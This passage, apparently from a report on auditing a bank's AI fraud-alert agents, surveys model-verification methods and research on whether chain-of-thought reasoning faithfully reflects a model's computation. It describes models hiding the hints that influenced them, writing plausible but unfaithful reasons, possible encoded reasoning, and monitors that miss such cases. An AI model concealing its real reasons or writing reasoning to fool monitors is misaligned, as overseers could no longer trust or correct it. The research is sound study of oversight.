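An error rate of 7.3% is good enough for screening but a poor basis for accusations. If five out of a hundred endpoints were impostors, the auditor would catch four or five of them and wrongly flag about seven honest ones. The impostors in this experiment were different models, so the figure doesn't show how well the test would recognise a quantized copy of the right one. Bruckner excluded models that always reason privately before answering, and these would include many of the models a bank might want for its judge. For a closed model, the trusted deployment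 is usually the developer's own API, so the test can expose a substitution by a reseller but not by the developer.

Even a flawless test of this kind would measure only an endpoint's general behaviour on the day of the test, so the inspector could not use it to prove which model answered seven particular calls last March.

### Attested hardware and cryptographic proofs

Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can both tie evidence to a particular computation without giving the customer the model's weights. The provider has to set up either method in advance.

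A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or change. The chip measures the software loaded into it and signs the measurement, which the customer compares with the published measurement of the right software and weights. Cai and colleagues found that running Llama-3-8B this way on an H100 GPU slowed it only slightly. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, which according to Song means trusting the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that exploit leaked signals. The measurement is also of little use if no outsider has examined the software it identifies.

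The redesigned visa lottery would publish a zero-knowledge proof. *NanoZK* (2026) describes how an auditor could use this kind of proof to check a model. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights. The auditor sends a prompt and receives an answer with a proof for every layer of the model. The auditor accepts the answer if each proof is valid for the committed weights and the layers connect correctly. The provider still sees the prompt. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the guarantee depends on cryptography rather than on a chip vendor, and checking such a proof takes little computation, but producing it is the bottleneck.

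Generating these proofs has been very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would have taken about 18 days. Newer systems are much faster, but Song objects that they prove a slightly different computation from the one the server ran. They convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, while the server uses floating point. The two versions can choose different tokens on long answers or when two tokens score almost equally, and then an honest provider can't prove the answer it gave.

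Song's own system leaves the server's arithmetic alone and checks a random sample of its steps, with an allowance for rounding. If half the steps were bad, the chance that 105 random samples would all miss them is $2^{-105}$. A dishonest provider could keep retrying, so Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts, which still leaves

$$2^{64} \times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41}$$

or less than one in a trillion.

At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every response and still pass. Song defends this by arguing that realistic cheating, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, makes nearly every step wrong. That is reasonable for a customer who wants the model they paid for, but it doesn't protect a verdict, which someone can reverse by changing one word. Lowering the threshold from half the steps to 10% would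 require about 6.6 times as much proving work and would still leave a single word unprotected.

| Method | What it establishes | Reported cost | Whom or what one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | the measured software and weights ran on a genuine chip | 3% less throughput with 64 simultaneous requests, 15% less with one (Cai and colleagues) | the chip's manufacturer |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the whole computation | the committed weights give this answer in whole-number arithmetic | 71–93 times as long as an eight-GPU server needs to process the prompt, for the fastest system Song knows of | the cryptography and the checking software |
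| Sampled proof (FlashProve-Next) | the provider holds a computation that fits the answer and is mostly correct | about 450 seconds on one GPU for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model | the same, plus the measured limits on rounding |

Trusted hardware is the only one of these methods that a bank freezing accounts could practically use for every call today. Proofs that take minutes could still suit occasional disputed cases, if the provider kept what it needed to produce them. The figures for FlashProve-Next come from its sole author, who also notes that there is no complete proof yet that its faster version reveals nothing private.

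### When only the final text survives

Sometimes there is no log, only text, such as parts of the debate that an employee pasted into a letter to the customer after removing the agents' names. For such cases, *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, a method that puts the evidence into the wording.

Each agent has a secret key that slightly raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others as it writes, in a pattern that depends on the preceding words. Readers can't see the pattern, but an auditor with a registry of all the keys can test the text for each agent's pattern. A single token provides almost no evidence, so the auditor averages over a sliding window, finds the points where the best-matching agent changes, and assigns each stretch of text between them to one agent.

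In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, given only the text, assigned less than 33% correctly. Nian and colleagues also repeated Du and colleagues' debate set-up to test whether the altered scores made the answers worse, and found no significant change in accuracy on arithmetic or school mathematics.

Recovering the agents' names only partly restores the ability to identify which agent caused a failure. On transcripts of failed tasks, three diagnostic procedures identified the responsible agent in 33% to 54% of cases with the original names, 22% to 24% with the recovered names, and at most 4% without names.

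Heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal. If the judge restates B's argument in its own words, those words carry the judge's pattern and B's contribution disappears from the trace. The method also assumes that the agents cooperate. Nian and colleagues leave deliberate removal and forgery out of scope, and a bank that held B's key might be able to produce text that the auditor would attribute to B. The signal also changes the scores that Token-DiFR recomputes, so a verifier using both methods would need the keys as well as the seed.

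## Whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation

A genuine record shows that agent B wrote in call 5 that the new phone number outweighed the customer's earlier transfer abroad, but not that the phone number made B switch from "dismiss" to "escalate". B's private reasoning mentions only that the other two agents recommend that the bank act. That reasoning is also just text, and something else may have caused the switch.

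A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working toward an answer. It is faithful to the degree that it reports the factors and steps that produced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses a similar definition from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who define faithfulness as the alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. Researchers cannot observe that whole process, so every test of faithfulness measures something narrower.

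### True reasons that decided nothing

Suppose the bank's software leaves the line "previous reviewer: escalate" at the top of an alert file. A model reads the file and writes that the phone number changed an hour before the payment, that the recipient is new and that the sum is large for this account, so the bank should escalate the alert. The inspector changes the line to "previous reviewer: dismiss" and reruns the model. It now writes that the customer sent a similar sum abroad last year, that the payment is within her limit and that the account holds enough money, so the bank should dismiss the alert.

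Every sentence in both texts is true, and both texts are legible (easy to follow) and plausible (convincing to a reader). But both are unfaithful, because neither mentions the reviewer's line, which decided the answer. The explanation "the previous reviewer said escalate, so I escalate" would be faithful, but the bank probably wouldn't want to defend that reason to a customer.

Faithfulness also differs from causal necessity. A chain of thought is causally necessary if the model would have answered differently without it. A model that can multiply 12 by 12 without writing anything may still write "10 times 12 is 120, 2 times 12 is 24, together 144". Deleting this text doesn't change the answer, but we can't tell from that alone whether the internal calculation took the same steps. Necessary text can also mislead. In the alert example, the reviewer's line may have led the model to list only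 suspicious facts, and that one-sided list may then have led it to answer "escalate". The answer might have changed without the list, but the list doesn't show the reviewer's influence.

### How information reaches the answer unwritten

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from the lists at earlier positions. The model selects one token to output only after the last layer. That token records very little of what the model computed at that position, but attention at later positions can still use the rest.

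The reviewer's line can therefore influence the answer in two ways that the written reasoning doesn't show. When the model chooses between "dismiss" and "escalate", it can attend directly to the line in the prompt, however many sentences lie in between. It can also carry information from the line in the values it computes for unrelated words. Zaman and Srivastava looked for this second effect after adding a professor's suggested answer to the prompt. They took chains of thought that never mentioned the professor and translated the model's intermediate values into words. In Llama-3.2-3B, words from the hint appeared in the inner layers, often where the text contained "answer" or "however" or began a new numbered step. Their presence doesn't prove that the model used them.

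Information moves only upwards through a model's layers, so a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as an output token. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers can fit, the model has to write something down. Written reasoning should therefore matter more on hard problems than on easy ones.

When extra reasoning tokens help a model, their meaning may not be the cause. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, cites an experiment in which meaningless filler tokens preserved much of the benefit on some tasks, presumably because they allowed the model to do more computation. Wang argues that researchers should by default look for a model's reasoning in its internal states and treat the text as a partial view of them. Wang also concedes that most existing studies change the text, the internal states and the amount of computation at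 once. A decisive experiment would keep the amount of computation equal and change only the meaning of the text.

### Planted hints

The best-known test gives the model a reason that the experimenters control.

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again, with an added hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. The experimenters keep the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one.
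4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The reported faithfulness rate is the share of hint-influenced answers for which the model acknowledges the hint. Miles Turpin and others introduced the approach in 2023 and found that hints changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic ran the first large test on reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models trained to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so in under 2% of cases.

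Young extended the test to twelve open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 300 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. With six kinds of hint, this came to 41,832 runs. The analysis covers 10,276 influenced cases and excludes a hint that only reordered the options. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. The acknowledgment rate averaged 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference between models.

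Models disclosed a leaked answer key most often (79.4%) and a claim that they had given the hinted answer in an earlier conversation least often (35.5%). A Stanford professor's opinion fell in between, at 53.9%. Agent B's situation in call 5 was closer to the low end of this range, because it read its own earlier answer and the opinions of two others.

In this test, a model's failure to mention the hint is good evidence of unfaithfulness, provided the hint caused the answer to change. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, at temperature zero through a commercial service. Answers from such services can vary even at temperature zero, so a few of the "influenced" answers may have changed by chance. Mentioning the hint is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the test checks only the factor that the experimenters planted.

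### The same model in private and in public

In a debate, the other agents usually read only the public argument. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) used the same runs to compare the models' private reasoning with the answer text users see. Software searched both texts for words linked to the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". Of 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer, 55.4% had at least one such word only in the private reasoning, 32.4% in both texts, 0.5% only in the answer, and 11.8% in neither.

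The models differed widely in how often they used a hint word in their private reasoning but not in their answer. Qwen3.5-27B did so in 19.6% of cases and Step-3.5-Flash in 94.7%. GPT-OSS-120B used a hint word in its private reasoning in 93% of cases and in none of its 819 answers.

These figures are rough. The word lists include "evaluation" for one hint and "source" for another, and both words can appear in any discussion of an exam question. Private reasoning is also typically longer, which gives it more chances to match. The study also counted every wrong answer that agreed with the hint, including any the model would have given without it. But a gap this large is unlikely to come from word counts alone. An inspector who reads only the public arguments will probably miss many influences that the private reasoning mentions.

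### Mention against dependence

A person or program has to decide whether a text acknowledges a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. A search for 38 word patterns found acknowledgments in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to check the cases where the search found none raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 alone found acknowledgments in 69.7%, the figure reported above.

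The classifiers use different criteria. The pattern search accepts text that only mentions the hint, such as "The professor suggests B, but let me work it out", whereas Sonnet had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. Any text that matched a pattern skipped the panel, so the combined method also accepts many bare mentions.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by patterns plus panel | Acknowledged, by Sonnet | Hint word only in private reasoning |
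|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 72.2% |
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 38.7% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 80.6% | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| A leaked answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% | 62.7% |

(The last column comes from the keyword study, which selected its cases slightly differently.)

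For the professor's opinion, the combined method accepted 883 cases that Sonnet did not, and Sonnet accepted 2 that the combined method did not. The two methods agreed on 56.5% of all the professor's-opinion cases, while random labels at the same overall rates would have agreed on about 54%. The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of twelve by the combined method and seventh by Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third.

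Young doesn't claim that any of the classifiers is right, and a language-model judge can be badly wrong. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgments it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Overall agreement can still be high if most texts contain no acknowledgment, because a judge that always answers "no" would usually be right.

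### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

Other tests keep the question the same and change the chain of thought. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Tamera Lanham and others, introduced several of them.

The simplest test is to shorten or remove the reasoning and ask for the answer immediately. If the answer stays the same, the missing text was unnecessary. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, ran this test on 100 school mathematics problems and counted a chain of thought as faithful if the model gave a different answer without it. GPT-5.2 scored 54%, DeepSeek-v3.2 44%, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Flash 26%. A model that can solve a problem with or without written reasoning scores zero on that problem, however accurate its reasoning is.

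Claude's score rose from 27% to 89% when Mehta generated five chains of thought per problem. Every chain came from the same prompt and settings, so generating more shouldn't change the average. A measurement error seems more likely than a change in how the model reasons.

The inspector can test whether a model uses what it has written by inserting a mistake. For example, the inspector could change 9,200 euros to 920 in B's reasoning and let B continue from there. If B then dismisses the alert, the text influenced the answer. If B still escalates, the result is harder to interpret, because B may have ignored the amount or taken the correct figure from the alert file without saying so.

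Paraphrasing a model's reasoning tests whether its wording contains a hidden code. A model could in principle store information in its choice of words that affects the answer but isn't part of the meaning a reader sees. A paraphrase keeps the meaning and destroys the code. Lanham and her co-authors paraphrased growing portions of the reasoning and let the model finish it. On most tasks, the more they paraphrased, the more often the model reached its original answer, whereas removing a code that mattered should have had the opposite effect. They concluded that any encoded reasoning was not an important source of the models' accuracy. They tested models from 2023, and their result leaves open whether the models used the plain meaning of the text.

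### Which steps matter

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. A step counts as necessary if removing it changes the answer, and as sufficient if it leads to the original answer on its own. They combine the two rates into one score:

$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

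The results varied widely between models, and between tasks for the same model. Removing a sentence from GPT-5.4's written reasoning changed its answer 0.1% of the time when it judged whether film reviews were positive, and 8.8% of the time on school mathematics. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 14.8% on reviews and 4.8% on mathematics. Two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 changed their answers 36–40% of the time on reviews and 91–93% on mathematics, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so about 88% of the time on both. Basu and Chakraborty call written reasoning "decorative" when it neither raises accuracy nor contains necessary steps, and "scaffolding" when it raises accuracy but no particular step matters. For example, Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the mathematics problems with written reasoning and 2% without, but removing a step changed its answer only about 1% of the time.

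"Decorative" is too strong a word. If an alert file shows a hijacked phone number and a recipient with three fraud reports, either fact is enough to escalate, so deleting the sentence about one won't change the answer, even if the model used both. Basu and Chakraborty's follow-up fits this explanation. For three models with low scores, necessity rose from 3–18% on made-up texts with a single clue to 28–35% on texts whose clues pointed in different directions.

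The highest scores are doubtful too. On film reviews, where the only answers are "positive" and "negative", o4-mini reached its original answer from a single sentence 1.6% of the time, while random guessing would match it about 50% of the time. A rate so far below chance suggests that the shortened prompts often produced no usable answer, which could easily be counted as a changed answer. The same doubt applies to Kimi-K2.5, which got 3% of the reviews right when it had to answer directly. Basu and Chakraborty tried other prompt formats and concluded that the models really could not answer without written steps, but random guessing between two answers would still score far higher.

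Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance without deleting anything. They stop the model just before a step, let it finish 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. They then do the same just after the step. If $V(s)$ is the probability before step $a$, given the text $s$ so far, and $Q(s,a)$ is the probability after it, the importance of the step is

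$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two sentences look alike, but only the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, changed the probability, raising it from about 52% to 94%.

Du, Hoyle and their co-authors then asked language models to pick out the important steps by reading. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but scored well below the best that the noise in the measurements allowed. Training a model for the task helped a good deal on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but much less on correct ones. The responses came from small Qwen3 models working on mathematics, so the shortfall may be larger or smaller for other models and tasks. Still, a reader who finds B's sentence about the phone number decisive has little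 reason to trust that impression.

This measure can also miss steps that the model needs. When a model adds up a long column of figures, its chance of reaching the right total may be 95% before every line. No single line changes that chance, so none counts as important, although the model may need all of them.

### Readings of internal states

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared what a model's internal values reveal with what the model has written so far. The study applied three methods at many points in each chain of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. A probe, a small classifier trained on the internal values, predicted the final answer. Forced answering cut off the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. A separate language model read the text up to that point and reported which answer the original model had settled on, if any.

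On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and forced answering could predict the final answer almost from the start, long before the reader could. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative, because it reads like deliberation when the model is already strongly confident. On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods started near chance, and for DeepSeek-R1 they improved at about the same pace. The average gap between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement for that model was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its text on hard questions also lagged behind the probe. The structure of a transformer would lead one to expect roughly this pattern.

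Phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" occurred almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift in confidence.

A probe shows that information about the answer is present, and forced answering shows that the model can already act on it, but neither shows that the later text is false. A model might settle on "escalate" after one line and then check the file for reasons against it. If it found one, that could change its answer. The text is still misleading about how undecided the model was while writing it.

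Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, try to detect unfaithful reasoning from a model's internal values. Their detector, VERITAS, starts with pairs of chains of thought for the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful. It finds how the internal values differ between the two, layer by layer and from the start of the text to the end, and expresses the differences as words. It then scores a new chain of thought by comparing its internal values with those words. Averaged over five datasets, its balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful texts) was 0.749 on Qwen3 and 0.737 on Llama 3.1, where guessing gives 0.5. The best competing methods reached 0.655 and 0.644. A language model that only read the text averaged about 0.58 on Qwen3.

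An inspector couldn't rely on this detector to judge a single argument. Suppose 25 of 100 arguments are unfaithful, and the detector correctly classifies about three quarters of the unfaithful arguments and three quarters of the faithful ones. It would flag about 19 of the 25 unfaithful arguments and about 19 of the 75 faithful ones, so half of the arguments it flagged would be faithful. Any errors in its training labels also carry over to its results, and it needs access to the model's internal values, which a customer of a closed API doesn't have.

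### What the rates are rates of

DeepSeek-R1 has been through most of these tests, and its results show how little a single percentage means.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1's result |
|---|---|
| Hints, in the 2025 study by Chen and others | 39% acknowledged |
| More explicit hints, judged by Sonnet | 74.8% acknowledged |
| The same cases, by word patterns plus panel | 94.8% acknowledged |
| Removal of steps, film reviews (smaller R1 models) | 36–40% of steps necessary |
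| Removal of steps, mathematics (smaller R1 models) | 91–93% of steps necessary |
| Probe against reader | answer readable early on MMLU, gradually on GPQA |

The studies used different model versions and hint wordings, which accounts for part of the spread. However, the 74.8% and 94.8% figures come from the same texts.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) concludes from this kind of research that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Zaman and Srivastava reply that most claims of widespread unfaithfulness come from the hint test, which counts incomplete reports as unfaithful. A few sentences can't list everything that happened inside a large network, and a text that leaves out the hint may still accurately describe how the model worked through the rest of the question.

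They support this with three experiments, mainly on small models. In the first, they applied other tests to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. Replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots changed the answer in up to 60% of cases, depending on the model and the hint. Making a model unlearn single reasoning steps often revealed at least one step that affected the answer.

They also sampled many chains of thought per question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the professor was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4b, though it stayed below 50% for the other two small models. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra samples hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava read the rise as a sign of incompleteness. But a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its samples would also reach 89% after 16, since

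$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

They acknowledge that the measure can't settle individual cases. The low single-sample rate is the relevant one for an audit, because the bank acted on one run.

Their mediation experiment is the most informative. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains of thought that the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions, the hint's direct and indirect effects are

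$$\text{direct} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

The indirect effect is measured by taking reasoning that the model wrote when given the hint and putting it after a question without the hint. For the professor hint, this reasoning made the hinted answer more likely for every small model on every task, even when it never mentioned the professor.

These texts therefore affected the answers, which counts against the view that models simply write their reasons after the fact. But a reader may still be unable to learn the cause of an answer from the text. A chain of thought can carry a hint's influence to the answer without naming the hint, much like the one-sided list of suspicious facts in the alert example.

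The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and by their account Barez and his co-authors accept that such text is useful for communication and monitoring, and want causal checks added to it. The researchers still disagree about whether leaving out one influence makes a report unfaithful. For an auditor, that depends on the claim. Leaving out the majority's influence could make the bank's claim false if the bank says the phone number is why B changed its answer, but it may not matter if the bank says only that B considered the number.

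### What this establishes about agent B

The rates above come mostly from exam questions with deliberately misleading hints, whereas agents A and C may have been right, so the rates are not the probability that B's argument is unfaithful. The experiments do establish that even if B's argument is convincing or true, that isn't enough to show why B switched. B's private reasoning is better evidence, since influences appear there far more often than in public text, but it can also be incomplete.

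The inspector can test B directly by running call 5 again with one thing changed. Removing the phone number from the alert file isn't enough if A and C also cite it, so it has to come out of their arguments as well. To test the pull of the majority, the inspector can reduce A's and C's messages to bare recommendations and then switch those from acting to dismissing. Suppose fifty runs of each version gave these results (the numbers are invented):

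| Version of call 5 | B escalates |
|---|---|
| Original | 46 of 50 |
| Phone number removed everywhere | 41 of 50 |
| A and C give only their recommendations, "investigate" and "escalate" | 43 of 50 |
| A and C give only the recommendation "dismiss" | 7 of 50 |

In these results, the phone number had little effect on B's decision, and the others' recommendations had a large effect. B would have named a minor factor in its public argument and left out the main one, and its private reasoning would have been more accurate. If B had instead escalated in 8 runs without the phone number and in 40 runs with both others recommending "dismiss", its public reason would have been accurate.

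Either result shows how B's model responds to this alert. To say that the phone number or the majority decided the original call, the inspector would also need to reproduce that call exactly and change only the factor in question. Even then, the test would cover only the factors somebody thought to vary. If an unnoticed line left over from a previous reviewer had influenced B, all four versions would have contained it.

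## What an examiner can conclude from readable reasoning

Agent B's private reasoning in call 5 mentions only the other agents' recommendations. The inspector might conclude from this that the majority influenced B, and that the phone number and any line left by a previous reviewer didn't. The first conclusion has better support than the other two.

A model's written reasoning is usually good evidence of what it considered. If B writes that the phone number changed an hour before the payment, and the alert file confirms this, B's model must have processed that fact, from the file or from another agent's argument. It is harder to tell whether a factor influenced the answer. To judge that, an examiner needs to know how often the model names a factor that influenced its answer and how often it names one that didn't.

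Suppose the inspector has 1,000 decisions like call 5, and the majority influenced B in half of them. B names the majority as a reason in 60% of the influenced decisions and, wrongly, in 5% of the others. (All these numbers are invented.)

| B's reasoning | Majority influenced B | It did not | Share influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| names the majority as a reason | 300 | 25 | 92% |
| does not | 200 | 475 | 30% |

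Bayes' rule gives the same result. With $F$ for "the factor influenced the answer" and $M$ for "the text names it as a reason",

$$P(F \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(M \mid F)\,P(F) + P(M \mid \neg F)\,P(\neg F)} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5} \approx 0.92$$

The inspector starts with a 50% estimate that the majority influenced B. That estimate rises to 92% if B's reasoning mentions the majority, but falls only to 30% if it doesn't. An estimate of 30% is still far too high for the inspector to tell the customer that the majority played no part.

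The asymmetry can reverse when the reason is one that sounds good. A fraud analyst would be expected to cite a changed phone number, so B might name it in 90% of the decisions it influenced and in 60% of those it didn't. A mention would then raise the estimated probability of influence only from 50% to 60%, while its absence would lower it to 20%. The inspector therefore needs both rates. Most of the hint tests estimate only the first, because they include only answers that the hint changed.

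### When the absence of a reason is informative

If B named the majority in 99% of the decisions the majority influenced, a text that didn't name it would lower the estimated chance of influence to about 1%. The strongest argument for relying on reasoning text is that the disclosure rate is very high for some kinds of behaviour.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why a model might write down the reasoning that matters. The model may *need* to, because the task takes more successive steps than its layers can perform, or it may only *tend* to, out of a habit it could drop. The need is more dependable, and Korbak and colleagues expect it to apply to many of the most severe risks, such as a model planning sabotage while avoiding detection. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites supporting work by Scott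 Emmons and others: on sufficiently difficult tasks, the written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation, so the model has to reveal it.

This argument holds only if the task is hard for the particular model, the model can't do the work without writing it out, and people can read the text. Korbak and colleagues warn that even then, the text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

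METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, tested the idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025).

1. The researchers chose mathematics problems that a model had failed in all of ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, so guessing was impractical.
2. They added one of 131 clues to the answer. Some simply stated it. Others needed work, such as an email containing a brainteaser and an instruction to add four to its solution.
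3. If the model now got the problem right, it must have used the clue.
4. They measured separately how often the model could work out each clue without writing anything.

METR examined 21,272 responses involving clues that the models could almost never work out without writing out their reasoning. Only three responses plausibly left out both the steps and any mention of the clue.

METR counted a response as faithful if it either acknowledged the clue or carried out the clue's calculation. In one example, a response attributes a multiplication to a dream, then does the clue's calculation correctly. It shows all the steps but gives a false source for them. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they often failed, even on complex clues. An examiner could therefore use the looser standard to check what B calculated, but not to find out where B got its reason.

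METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the problem and the other model's response, but not the clue, and decide whether that model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without. It did almost as well on trivial clues, which models often left unmentioned. This was probably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a real derivation.

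A reader has no such help with Agent B's decision. The file contains several good reasons to escalate, so written reasoning that cites them looks complete whether or not they influenced B's choice. Choosing among three options also takes few steps, so B doesn't need to write anything down. The argument from necessity would apply better if B had to trace the payment through a dozen accounts.

METR's conditions were favourable in other ways. The researchers kept only clues that a model could solve at least 95% of the time, and they used what they call a rather unnatural prompt to make models rely on the clues. Without that prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many clues more than 85% of the time.

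Anthropic found in its hint tests that faithfulness was lower on average for harder questions. This seems to contradict the argument from necessity, but a hard question can come with an easy hint. The three Anthropic hints that METR replicated were trivial for every model it tested, so the models did not need to reason about them in writing, however hard the question was.

### How researchers measure monitorability

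Monitorability is how reliably a reader of a model's reasoning can detect a specified property of its behaviour. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI measures this instead of faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its text is then not fully faithful, but a reader who knows the multiplication table can still follow it. Monitoring fails if the relevant information is missing and the reader can't fill it in, or if it is present but the reader can't understand it.

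In these tests, a second model acts as the reader and answers a question about the first one. The questions are of three kinds:

- Did an added hint or other controlled change influence the answer?
- Which steps did the model take, for instance which theorems did it use in a proof?
- Does the behaviour have a certain property, such as cheating on a programming task?

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines the simple form of the score, g-mean², as the share of real cases the reader catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A reader that always answers "yes" scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. The rates from METR's experiment would give about 0.96.

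The first kind of question needs an adjustment. Suppose B escalates an alert in 12 of 30 runs without the line "previous reviewer: escalate" and in 24 of 30 runs with it. The estimated effect is

$$\widehat{TE} = \hat p_1 - \hat p_0 = 0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$$

so about half of the 24 escalations would probably have happened anyway, and nobody can tell which half. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) raises this problem: researchers compute the score from observed answers, but whether the line *caused* a particular answer depends on what the model would have done without it.

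Small samples caused another error. When a change has no real effect, about half of the measured effects are still above zero by chance, and the original method counted all of those as cases the reader should detect. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is large enough to count and the other 40% to calculate the score. In one test, this kind of noise had made monitorability seem to fall late in a model's training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, uses the same published tests and a similar split.

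*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* uses a method that takes less work. It gives a language model a standard prompt and has it rate how legible a text is and how much of the necessary reasoning it covers. But a text could score well on both even if the reasons it gives, though true, had no effect on the decision.

A bank could use the more expensive method on its own alerts. It would run B many times with and without the reviewer's line, then have a reader guess from the reasoning alone whether the line had influenced the answer. The inspector could then use estimated rates in Bayes' rule instead of invented ones.

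### What weakens the evidence

**Training.** Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, without grading the reasoning. If they also reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write acceptable reasons regardless of what influenced it. In the invented example, suppose such training made B mention the majority in only 10% of influenced decisions, down from 60%. If B's text then didn't mention the majority, the inspector's estimate would be 49%, almost where it started.

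Training can also affect the reasoning indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights often produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answer to please people may change the reasoning too. Rewarding only correct answers can make the reasoning less readable, since the reward doesn't depend on readability.

Developers have also graded reasoning by accident. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, models that scored transcripts during some of OpenAI's recent training runs could see the reasoning. OpenAI found no clear damage to monitorability, and the outside reviewer mostly agrees with its analysis. A second Redwood post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, describes a similar error at Anthropic. The error exposed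 about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function, also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Exposure alone doesn't show that the reasoning became less informative, but a bank's inspector has little chance of finding such an error in a transcript if the developers can overlook it.

The experiments with probes suggested that a model may settle on its answer well before its text shows this. Young cites work by Ye and others which found that, after a point 70–85% of the way through the reasoning, further text has less and less influence on the answer. If the phone number first appears in B's last few sentences, B may have added it to support a choice it had already made.

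OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in tests where nobody encouraged the model to hide anything, a reader who saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of text. This was mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing or almost nothing. The gap narrowed when the researchers compared longer texts of equal length.

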